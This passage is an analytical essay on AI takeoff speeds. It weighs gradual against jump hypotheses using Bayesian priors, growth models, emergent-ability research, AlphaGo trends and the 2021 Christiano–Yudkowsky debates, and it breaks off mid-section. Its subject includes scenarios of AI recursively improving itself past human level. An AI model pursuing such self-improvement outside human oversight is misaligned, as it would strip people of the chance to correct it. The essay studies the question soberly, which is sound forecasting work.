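# Priors over continuous and discontinuous AI takeoff, and what each hypothesis leaves open

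## Defining takeoff and deciding what counts as a jump

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) at about human level to AI far beyond it, along with the effects of that transition on the world. Forecasters disagree about how long it will take and whether it will proceed in steps of the size seen so far or include a jump, meaning a gain on a stated measure much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that interval. Much planning depends on whether there will be a jump, because ordinary steps would let people study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist, and a jump would leave them without that practice.

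Four hypotheses recur in the literature. The gradual hypothesis, whose main advocate is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that heavy investment makes AI improve in small steps, so slightly weaker systems with large effects come before very powerful ones. The jump hypothesis, whose main advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that some insight or threshold yields general intelligence, and its effects arrive with no precursor of comparable scale. The feedback hypothesis is that AI speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates continuously and may become very fast. The slow-diffusion hypothesis is that adoption, regulation and physical limits spread AI's effects over decades, whatever happens to capability in the laboratory. A person can believe more than one of these at once. Christiano, for example, also accepts the feedback loop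 and expects it to start weakly.

The debate goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected change over decades or centuries, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will make the worse version first. In late 2021 MIRI published a long series of conversations in which Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the question. Their positions were a little closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

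### Priors, evidence and base rates

Much of the disagreement is about which probabilities to start from before counting any evidence. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a block of flats where the caretaker has logged 100 earlier alarms, of which 5 were fires and 95 were burnt toast. The logged alarms are a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present one. The base rate of fire in that class is 5 in 100. A resident who knows nothing else can take 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, as her prior, the probability she gives to fire before the next piece of evidence.

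Then she smells burning plastic. If that smell accompanies 60% of fires and 6% of toast alarms, it is ten times as probable with a fire as with toast, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying her odds by 10 gives 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. The alarm is equally loud for fires and for toast, so its loudness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate. Learning that the smoke comes from the fourth floor should not change it either, because neither hypothesis gives a narrow range for the floor, which is therefore unconstrained, or left open. She might also have chosen a different reference class, such as alarms at three in the morning, when few people make toast, and started from a higher probability. People who disagree about takeoff often disagree mainly about which reference class to use.

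### Speed is one thing and continuity another

Takeoff speed is how long the passage lasts in calendar time. It is easy to assume that a fast takeoff must contain a jump, and the assumption is false. *Modelling Continuous Progress* separates the two properties with a small extension of an equation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Let I be the intelligence of the best system and c the constant effort that people put into improving it. With no help from AI, growth is exponential: dI/dt = cI. Once the system can contribute to its own improvement, the equation becomes

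dI/dt = cI + s · f(I) · I², where f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − A))).

The function f is the fraction of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 around A, the level that represents artificial general intelligence (AGI). The parameter d controls how abruptly f rises; when d is infinite, self-improvement goes from impossible to fully possible at a single point. The parameter s controls how strong self-improvement is once it works. The model is a poor forecast because its squared term sends intelligence to infinity in finite time. It is still useful for varying d and s independently.

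There are four combinations. A large d with a large s gives the abrupt, rapid takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2008. A small d with a large s gives something like the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. A small d with a small s resembles Hanson's decades of piecemeal invention. A large d with a small s, which gives a sudden but slow takeoff, gets the least attention. With s at 0.1, the model produces a much slower takeoff even when self-improvement switches on fairly abruptly. For example, a laboratory might find a missing insight overnight and then need years of experiments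 to get much out of it.

In the model, a smoother takeoff also brings the large effects sooner for the same underlying difficulty. With d at 0.5, the system reaches the AGI level at time 1.5, whereas with a sharp switch it gets there only after time 2, because partial self-improvement helps throughout the smooth case. Raemon (2024) objects to the word "slow" for this reason in the title of a forum post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

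### A measure, a time step and an observer

We can't say whether AI progress is continuous until we specify what we are measuring, at what intervals, and from what vantage point.

The most usable definition comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a progress measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a measure has been rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 60 in a single advance, the advance is worth six years of trend. Measuring in years allows comparison between fields as different as chess programs and ships, but the result depends on judgment about how to draw the earlier trend. For example, the same page puts a 2007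 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which uses ratings from the same Swedish association, reports a four-year jump in 2008 and none above ten years between 1984 and 2018.

Two cases fall outside the definition. When a measure starts at zero, the first unit counts as infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. The first Xootr scooter, for example, added more to the number of Xootr scooters than all of earlier history had. AI Impacts handles such starts separately because every new product has one and few of them matter. A feedback loop is also not strictly a jump, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one from outside.

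The spacing of observations matters because people do not react to every point on a curve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate stays constant, yet an observer who checks once a year and cares only about human-scale results sees a jump.

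Continuity can be measured against the inputs to AI progress instead of time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump relative to computing power (compute), research effort and data. It makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, capability might rise sharply within months and still be on trend relative to research effort, because the automated effort rose sharply too. The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided that they are not too large (no leap from complete incapacity to reliable success), not too frequent, and confined to narrow skills. This definition is sensible for a company that can monitor its own inputs, but it is not much help to a government that needs eighteen months to pass a law,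 because capability could still jump in that time.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on who is observing it. A developer sees every intermediate version of a system, while the public sees only the released ones, so steady progress inside a company can look like a sudden jump to everyone else. Outsiders also sometimes discover capabilities before the developer does. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders will find a new way to draw more ability out of a model already in wide use, giving users capabilities that the developer never tested.

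### Which measure

Benchmark scores are the most common measure and one of the more misleading. They have a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%, so a steady gain in the underlying skill appears as a flat stretch, a steep climb and a second flat stretch. Averages over many tasks are more predictable. Shah and colleagues cite research in which aggregate scores could be predicted across a tenfold increase in compute with an error of up to 20 percentage points. That is still a loose prediction, since a 20-point difference can determine whether a system is good enough to be a product.

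Another approach is to fix a result and measure the compute needed to reach it. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 over the next seven years. For language models, the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This measure has no ceiling and allows comparison across decades. But it can only track results that somebody has already achieved, and the jump hypothesis is about new ones.

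The length of task a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, also has no ceiling. Its drawback is that the curve depends on the required success rate, and the arithmetic in the next part shows why.

Revenue depends on what customers will pay, so it rises only when a system becomes worth buying, and then only as fast as buyers adopt it. It also tends to smooth out technical change, because a new product usually replaces something nearly as good. AI Impacts gives the example of a better audio player, which can spread to countless machines at almost no cost but replaces a slightly worse player on each one.

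World output is the smoothest measure of all because it sums almost everything. Christiano framed his prediction in doublings of world output. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this smoothness makes it a poor detector of AI progress, since AI will barely affect output until it can bypass the economy's many bottlenecks. The way statisticians calculate such totals adds to the problem. If AI makes half the goods in a price basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other prices unchanged, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes the same goods ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs 50%, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do moves the index by only five points.

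### Ten steps, and the quarrel over emergent abilities

If a system gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a mistake, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. It finishes 11% of the time at 80% per step, 20% at 85%, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Three equal gains of five points per step therefore take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, and half of the rise comes with the last gain. Over the same range, the longest task that it completes half the time grows from about three steps to about thirteen, and would reach nearly seventy at 99% per step. Real systems can often check and correct their work, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the sharp rise in finished tasks does not depend on a breakthrough.

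The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that are absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Multi-step reasoning was one example. If they were right, AI progress was already full of jumps. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring produced much of the effect. Exact-match scoring gives no credit unless the entire answer is right, and multiple-choice accuracy gives none unless the model ranks the right option highest. Most of the supposed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, used one of these two measures. With scores that give partial credit, such as the number of edits needed to correct an answer, the curves became smoother.

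*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a benchmark can report a jump when the underlying score grows smoothly. Suppose a model's hidden score z grows slowly with its scale s, as z = a log s + b, and the benchmark reports success only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The reported ability then jumps from 0 to 1 at τ, even though z has no jump there. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation, in which the seemingly new abilities reflect a predictable improvement in using examples in the prompt, together with extra training in following instructions.

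Some transitions stay sharp even when the scoring is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) counters Schaeffer's team with a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear once a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous quantities during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same point, which a scoring cutoff on one test could hardly explain.

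Whether a capability appears to jump can depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of a model to add numbers, varying the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the ability to handle longer sums than those in training fell into two clusters, high and low. A scaling curve drawn from a single seed could therefore show a smooth line or a sudden breakthrough, depending on whether the runs happened to switch clusters from one model size to the next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) investigated the cause in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. The abrupt gains came when a model learned particular attention patterns, that is, which earlier words to draw on for the task. Earlier work it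 builds on had found that the chance of success rises with scale.

If that carries over to large models, a forecaster could predict the average of many runs quite well and still be surprised by any one of them. That would limit the forecast's usefulness, since frontier developers don't train many copies of their largest model. But the models studied are tiny by commercial standards, and the skills are narrow. A system with thousands of skills, each appearing at its own random time, might well improve smoothly overall.

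*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish real jumps from artefacts of scoring. The same models are scored with the original measure and a continuous one, and the continuous curve is fitted below the threshold to predict the scale at which the jump should appear. A jump at the predicted scale is an artefact, whereas a break in the continuous curve itself, with thresholds and rounding removed, is real. As of November 2026, the evidence was mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases, and that it remains open which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism inside the model.

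This evidence should shift views about takeoff less than either camp has sometimes supposed. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for tasks on which a model went from chance to above 90% in one increase of scale and found only a few. One was a set of arithmetic word problems with GPT-3, another was a deliberately misleading test with GPT-4, and both involved roughly ten times more compute than the previous model. Most reported jumps were under 50 percentage points. So large leaps are rare even on single tasks. Yet Shah and colleagues concede that smooth alternative scores may not help much, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result and researchers tend to find the smooth score only after the surprise. For example, if an attacker breaches a bank's security, the harm is the same even if the attacker's edit distance had been improving steadily.

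### AlphaGo on two graphs

In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that this was at least a decade ahead of trend. Go players and programs have Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. On a graph of rating against calendar time, the case for a jump is strong even by the estimates of Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent. Christiano estimated in 2021 that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and that AlphaGo's self-taught successor of 2017 was some 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which puts the successor eleven years ahead of trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years after allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated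 by self-play.

In *CGOS max rating graph*, Yamashita (2020) plotted ratings from a server where Go programs play each other, and found a big jump on the full 19×19 board when deep learning arrived in 2016. On the small 9×9 board, improvement looked very difficult. The server was shut from 2012 to 2015, so the graph has no points for the years just before the jump, and such a gap makes almost any rise look steeper.

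Progress in Go can also be plotted against hardware instead of time. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, could find no rival program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The only rival he knew for certain to use GPUs was Facebook's, whose largest version had 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs. Changes in hardware alone moved AlphaGo from a rating of around 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional. With a single GPU, it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest of them. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier teams. Brundage thought the win came perhaps a few years early relative to the raw trend, but not obviously early after accounting for hardware, data and effort. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and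 predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by one year.

The two graphs differ partly because Brundage was writing just before AlphaGo's match with the champion Lee Sedol, while Christiano's calculation used a later, considerably stronger system. But most of the disagreement comes from the choice of axis. Adjusting for hardware is appropriate for judging whether a single insight transformed the field, but not for judging how much warning Go professionals had, because nobody warned them about the hardware either.

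The shape of a progress curve also depends on the metric chosen for the vertical axis. Linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning, because those odds equal 10 to the power of the rating difference divided by 400. A steady gain of 200 points a year therefore multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by about 3.2 every year. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that exponential growth in hardware gave AlphaGo only a roughly linear gain in Elo, which sounds like diminishing returns, but the same gain is exponential when measured in odds.

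### Whether "continuous" is the right word

Some participants would rather drop the term, because continuity in the mathematical sense has very little to do with what forecasters want to know. A logistic curve is continuous but hard to extrapolate before it bends. When it has reached 1% of its ceiling, it differs from an exponential by only 1%, so slightly noisy data will fit almost any ceiling. A staircase with equal steps changes only in discontinuous jumps, yet it is easy to extrapolate after the first three or four.

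The objection also applies to the two main camps. One can picture both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's worlds as a series of discrete advances arriving at random, frequent and small in Christiano's but rare and large in Yudkowsky's, so neither is continuous. On this account, the camps disagree about how closely future AI progress will resemble past progress, and the objectors would prefer terms such as "historical" and "ahistorical", or "regular" and "irregular". That distinction bears directly on whether anyone will notice that dangerous capabilities are near, and on how much the failures of weaker systems can teach about stronger ones.

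The objection seems right about the word, but it is weaker against the idea of a jump, at least when jumps are measured in years of trend, because that definition already compares an advance with what the past record would predict. The steps of a regular staircase are part of its trend and do not count as jumps, whereas the first step after a long flat stretch does. The change of wording shows that resemblance to the past is always in some particular respect. Two forecasters can both expect the future to be like the past and still expect quite different futures, if one projects the average slope of the last decade and the other projects the rate at which the slope has been increasing.

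## Testing whether simplicity favours steady progress

One argument for starting from steady progress is that it is the simpler hypothesis. A trend that continues takes fewer words to describe than one that continues until 2037 and then leaps, and when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one deserves the higher prior. This argument holds against a leap of a stated size in a stated year, but it is much weaker against the hypothesis that a leap will come at some point. It also leaves open whether simplicity should apply to the curve or to the process that produces it.

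### What a break costs

Description length measures simplicity as the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write a hypothesis down in an agreed language. A hypothesis L bits long gets a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its prior. Longer hypotheses have to get lower priors because each extra bit doubles the number of hypotheses that one can write, and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

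Suppose a forecaster has drawn a straight line through past AI progress and wants a prior for the next 40 years. Her first hypothesis is that the line continues. Her second is that it continues apart from one jump, which means she must also specify the jump's year and size. If she distinguishes 32 possible sizes, there are 1,280 combinations, and specifying one takes log₂ 1,280, or about 10.3 bits, with 5.3 for the year and 5 for the size. A jump of the seventeenth size in 2037 therefore starts with less than a thousandth of the weight of the unbroken line.

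The jump hypothesis is that a jump will come in some year, at some size, so its prior is the sum over all 1,280 versions. Adding them up exactly cancels the 10.3 bits needed to specify one version. The only remaining bits are those needed to state that there is a jump and that two numbers describe it. Nothing about AI determines how many bits that takes. If it takes three, steady progress is favoured 8 to 1 and the jump hypothesis has a prior of 11%. If it takes one, the prior is 33%, and if it takes five, it is 3%.

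Statisticians get the same penalty without counting bits. A hypothesis with an extra free parameter spreads its probability over the parameter's possible values, so it gives less to the actual outcome than a hypothesis that allows only that outcome. The penalty can be mild. Suppose ten years pass without a jump. The unbroken-line hypothesis gave that a probability of 1, while the one-jump hypothesis, with its date spread evenly over 40 years, gave it 30/40. The likelihood ratio is 4/3, which moves odds of 8 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Even thirty quiet years give a ratio of only 4. A quiet decade is much stronger evidence against a hypothesis of frequent jumps. If each year had a one-in-five chance of a jump, ten quiet years would have a probability of 11%, and the ratio would be about 9. A smooth record is therefore good evidence that jumps are not common, but poor evidence against a single late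 one.

### The curve or the law behind it

A simple law can produce a complicated curve. Kepler's elliptical orbits are more complicated than circles, but Newton's law of gravity, which produces them, fits on one line. If the preference for simplicity should apply to the process behind AI progress, then the straightness of the graph so far matters less than it seems.

Let A be the ability of the best AI system, and suppose that researchers make faster progress when they have better AI to work with. A very simple law for this is

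dA/dt = c·A^p,

where c sets the overall speed and p measures how strongly progress depends on the ability already reached. When p is 0, existing ability makes no difference and A rises in a straight line. When p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. Below 1 the percentage falls as A rises, and above 1 it climbs. Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating from A = 1 at the start gives

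A = [1 + (1 − p)·c·t]^(1/(1 − p)),

or A = e^(ct) in the special case p = 1. With c at 0.5 a year, three nearby values of p give these results:

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The law would stop applying before it reached infinity, because chips or electricity would run short. The three laws have the same form and the same number of parameters. Perhaps an exponent of exactly 1 deserves a bonus of a few bits at most for being a round number.

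Early data barely separate the three curves. After two years, neighbouring columns differ by roughly 10%, which is within the error of most measures of AI ability. A real forecaster has a harder task, because she also has to estimate c from the same observations. If she adjusts c so that all three curves reach 2.72 in year two, their values in year one are 1.69, 1.65 and 1.61, which she would struggle to tell apart. By year ten they reach about 42, 148 and 139,000, and the third becomes infinite a year later.

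None of these laws contains a break, but the third can look as if it does. Suppose an observer fits an exponential to the first two years of the p = 1.2 column and keeps using it. Between years eight and nine, A rises from 3,125 to 100,000, a gain that would have taken about six years at the early rate. The observer would report something much like a jump.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their first long exchange on the subject, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the doubling times kept halving, research speed would grow with an exponent of 2, and the intervals from six months onward would add up to one year. Christiano is the main advocate of the gradual hypothesis, but he expects a single continuing process that may end very steeply, rather than a straight line.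 The actual exponent depends on the returns to AI research, which have to be established empirically and can't be inferred from simplicity.

Yudkowsky's nuclear example, from the same exchange, shows an even sharper change from an equally simple law. When an atom splits in a nuclear pile, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so N neutrons become N·k^n after n generations. If the pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, the expected number after 10,000 generations is 0.05 when k is 0.999 and about 22 million when k is 1.001. The builder can move k smoothly between these values, and nothing special happens to the pile itself as k passes 1.

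Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's claim that AI with a mediocre ability to improve itself will come before AI that does it very well, but denied that this was reassuring, since "before" might mean five days where Christiano's readers imagine five years. As an example, he said that physicists at the University of Chicago had an almost-critical nuclear pile one hour before they had the first critical one.

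The example shows that a smooth, simple law need not produce a smooth output, but not that AI research has such a threshold or that crossing one is quick. When the multiplication factor k is 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That is a short time in a reactor core, but it would be 58 years if a generation meant a month of AI research. Christiano similarly replied that years before any system could run away in a day, an earlier one would be able to do so in a month, and would already have done so. In the pile, this corresponds to k passing 1.001 on its way to 1.1, where doubling takes about seven generations. The two men therefore disagree about how fast k rises once it is above 1, relative to the length of a generation, and neither answer is simpler than the other.

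### Steady on which axis?

Progress that is steady on a linear scale is not steady on a logarithmic one. If a score starts at 100, a gain of 10 points a year is a straight line on a linear scale, while a gain of 10% a year is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. After twenty years, the score is 300 in the first case and 673 in the second. Anyone who predicts steady progress has to say which kind they mean, and the first few years of data often fit both.

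Each of the three growth laws in the table plots as a straight line against time if the vertical scale is chosen to suit it. For p = 1.0, the logarithm of A rises by 0.5 a year. For p = 0.8, the fifth root of A rises by 0.1 a year. For p = 1.2, the fifth root of 1/A falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero in year ten. People rarely plot fifth roots, but they often plot reciprocals, because the time a machine takes to do a job is the reciprocal of its speed. Suppose an AI needs 100 hours for a fixed research task, and 10 fewer each year after that. The decline looks steady, but extending it predicts zero hours, and therefore infinite speed, in year ten.

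The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general form of this problem in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for emeralds dug up after that date. Which hypothesis is shorter depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" seems more complicated to us because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

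Description length can be partly defended, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. That helps little here, because the hypotheses differ by only a few bits and the data end before the disputed stretch begins. Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have long used for successful predictions. By that standard, a logarithmic axis is a respectable choice for computing power, where it has worked for decades, and a trend that changes on an arbitrary date is as suspect as "grue". But the standard doesn't distinguish an exponent of 1.0 from one of 1.2.

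The choice of axis may also explain why so few people change their minds. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post, suggests that intuitions about continuity come mostly from how people do mathematics, and that a clever person can usually reinterpret a new observation to fit those intuitions. AlphaGo is easy to reinterpret because its two graphs look so different. The post's main evidence is that Christiano and Yudkowsky had moved so little towards each other by late 2021. This evidence is weak, since a commenter doubted that they had discussed takeoff at all since 2018.

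### Whose story needs the extra assumption

In the 2021 conversations, each side accused the other of assuming something extra. The researcher Carl Shulman argued against a jump in a September discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. His default model already included feedback from AI to better hardware and software, with growth becoming extreme at the end. He objected to adding a secret algorithm that, with no weaker predecessors, delivers a massive leap just as that feedback is starting. He called this a "separate, additional miracle" and gave it a big probability penalty. He argued that the history of technology and of computer science shows that progress is not concentrated in a few enormous ideas when thousands or millions of people contribute.

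A hypothesis in which a leap coincides with the explosion can be penalised for the rarity of such leaps and for the coincidence. The first penalty depends on the historical record, while description length can help measure the second. If the leap could come in any of 40 years and has to fall in the same year as the explosion, specifying its date adds 5.3 bits. If the leap sets off the explosion, as in Yudkowsky's hypothesis, the two events share one date and those bits aren't needed.

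Shulman conceded part of this, since he thought a milestone is disproportionately likely to fall within an unusually large advance. Suppose AI has 100 units of progress left to make, in 80 steps of one unit and one step of 20. If the threshold for general intelligence is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the large step has a 20% chance of crossing it, despite being one step in 81. Shulman still expected most milestones to fall outside such steps, and in this example the chance of that is 80%. His argument is strong against a leap that merely happens to coincide with the explosion, but the only part that applies to a leap that causes the explosion is that large leaps are rare.

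Yudkowsky had made the opposite charge about a week earlier, while commenting on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. For that to happen, Yudkowsky said, someone must build an AI general enough to double the world economy, but not general enough to improve itself or to take over every other kind of work. Businesses must adopt it quickly despite regulation, and nobody can find anything deeper during those four years. He said this was asking for "a specific miracle" and calling it the default.

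He also rejected the inference that similar designs have similar effects. A precursor with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability, let alone 95% of the impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Finally, he asked what readers would think of an essay that reversed the argument, starting from a fast takeoff and showing that no argument for a slow one was conclusive.

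The mirror-image essay is a good test, because an argument that works just as well with the sides exchanged gets its conclusion from its starting point. Yudkowsky is also right that a forecast about world output contains several assumptions, and that calling it the default doesn't remove the need to justify them. But the assumptions he lists count mainly against the economic version. Christiano's more modest claim is that whatever the first world-changing system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing less well. That claim requires neither fast regulators nor a four-year pause. The jump hypothesis also makes assumptions. It requires that there be a core of general intelligence that partial versions don't give access to, that large numbers of well-funded researchers miss it until late, and that the first working version already be powerful.

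One part of the exchange shows how to account for an extra assumption. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for jumps is that humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Christiano replied in the essay that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, as AI developers are, and that the prior probability of this explanation limits how far the human case can shift anyone's view. The arithmetic is right. If the explanation has probability q on the gradual hypothesis and makes the human leap unsurprising, then the gradual hypothesis gave the leap a probability of about q or more. The likelihood ratio in favour of jumps therefore can't exceed roughly 1/q, which is 4 if q is 25% and 50 if q is 2%. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't have very good priors. He was disputing the value of q, which is the right quantity to argue about.

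Christiano gave his plainest defence on 28 September, in a discussion with Ngo and colleagues. He said it felt like "the simplest thing in the world" to expect future progress in a field to resemble past progress in it, just as he expects future elections to resemble past ones. He thought that Yudkowsky must be doing nearly the same thing, or else he would be surprised every time batteries and microscopes had another year of ordinary improvement. On this argument, anyone who treats general intelligence as an exception has to explain what makes it different, not just point out that exceptions occur. But expecting the future to resemble the past doesn't pick out a curve, because every column of the table resembles its own past.

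Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the record of other fields should matter. Impact is not a concept in physics, he said, so he could see no mechanism that would keep the first version of every technology feeble, and the power of the first general AI should depend on how intelligence works. Two replies seem fair. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, said in the earlier discussion that comparing bridges with AI requires only that people are trying hard to improve both. Rohin Shah of DeepMind added that if large sudden effects are rare across many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows it, and one expects that reason to keep applying until specific evidence suggests otherwise.

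Shah's illustration was a randomly generated claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should give the claim a probability below 10%, but should raise it a great deal on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Bensinger replied that we already have the equivalent evidence about AI, since human intelligence has taken over the world once. Shah saw no reason to treat brains as a different kind of thing from the neural networks of the day. They disagreed about whether anyone yet had such evidence about AI, but both could accept continuity as the default for someone without it.

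Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint was about how to decide which cases gradualism covers. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, although there are billions of humans with much the same brain. Gradualist reasoning would seem to predict plenty of near-equals. Christiano thought the case irrelevant, because technologies and AI benchmarks are much closer to future AI than the careers of executives are. On 1 October Yudkowsky asked whether gradualism was then like saying that "the coin always comes up heads on Heady occasions", where some obscure intuition determines which occasions are Heady. Like "grue", the word "Heady" can make a rule very short by hiding all the complexity in the word's definition.

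The Apple story is weak evidence. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on what an acquaintance had told him. Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger than his example. Christiano had already predicted a version of it on 24 September. He expected to say that AlphaGo's self-taught successor was roughly on the trend for deep learning, and he expected Yudkowsky to object that nobody had been measuring that trend beforehand.

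In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a new case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play. One estimate was that its predecessor would have needed four times as much data to do as well. Christiano said he didn't have to "defy or excuse" such a gain, since few people had been working on the problem and progress on it had been fast for years. Yudkowsky replied that most of the smooth benchmark graphs that seemed to favour Christiano also came from fields with little money in them, so they should count for just as little. Yudkowsky's reply is correct, and it removes much of the evidence people cite for smoothness.

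Someone can still apply Christiano's boundaries before knowing the outcome, so they aren't arbitrary. He stated them as two tendencies, without claiming that either always holds: giant jumps are unusual where many people are making slow, steady progress, and many people will be trying where a lot of money is at stake. He agreed that his forecast also assumes transformative AI will come from a heavily funded mainstream and not from a neglected area like low-data Atari. So the gradual hypothesis needs an extra premise about where the money will be, which people can check.

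Christiano also pointed out that being more open to surprises, as his opponent was, hurts a forecaster's score in fields where none occur. Suppose Christiano gives each of ten fields a 10% chance of a surprise like EfficientZero, and a more open-minded forecaster gives each a 30% chance. If one field produces a surprise, the open-minded forecaster gains a factor of three on that field but loses on the other nine, and ends up behind by a factor of about 3.2. If three fields do, she ends up ahead by a factor of about 4.6. Either result is useful evidence only if they wrote down the ten fields before looking.

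## Setting limits on the size of a jump

Simplicity can at most suggest how likely a jump is, but planning also depends on the jump's size. Laws and safety tests might still work after an advance equal to five years of progress at the trend rate, but probably not after one equal to five hundred. The forecaster who allowed for 32 possible sizes in the simplicity calculation had already decided how big the largest could be. That decision would determine much of what she later believed, even if she had no grounds for it.

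### A flat prior needs a cap

People who know nothing about a quantity often fall back on the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes's statement of it, which is roughly that alternatives get the same probability if there is no known reason to favour one over another. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors but breaks down for a quantity with no upper limit.

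*Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers 2023) explains the failure with a lottery that has a ticket for every whole number. Suppose a jump could be worth any whole number of years of progress at the trend rate, and each number has the same probability p. The probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if p is above zero and to zero if p is zero, so no value of p works. The same problem arises for a continuous quantity, which can have a flat distribution between 0 and 1 but not over all positive numbers.

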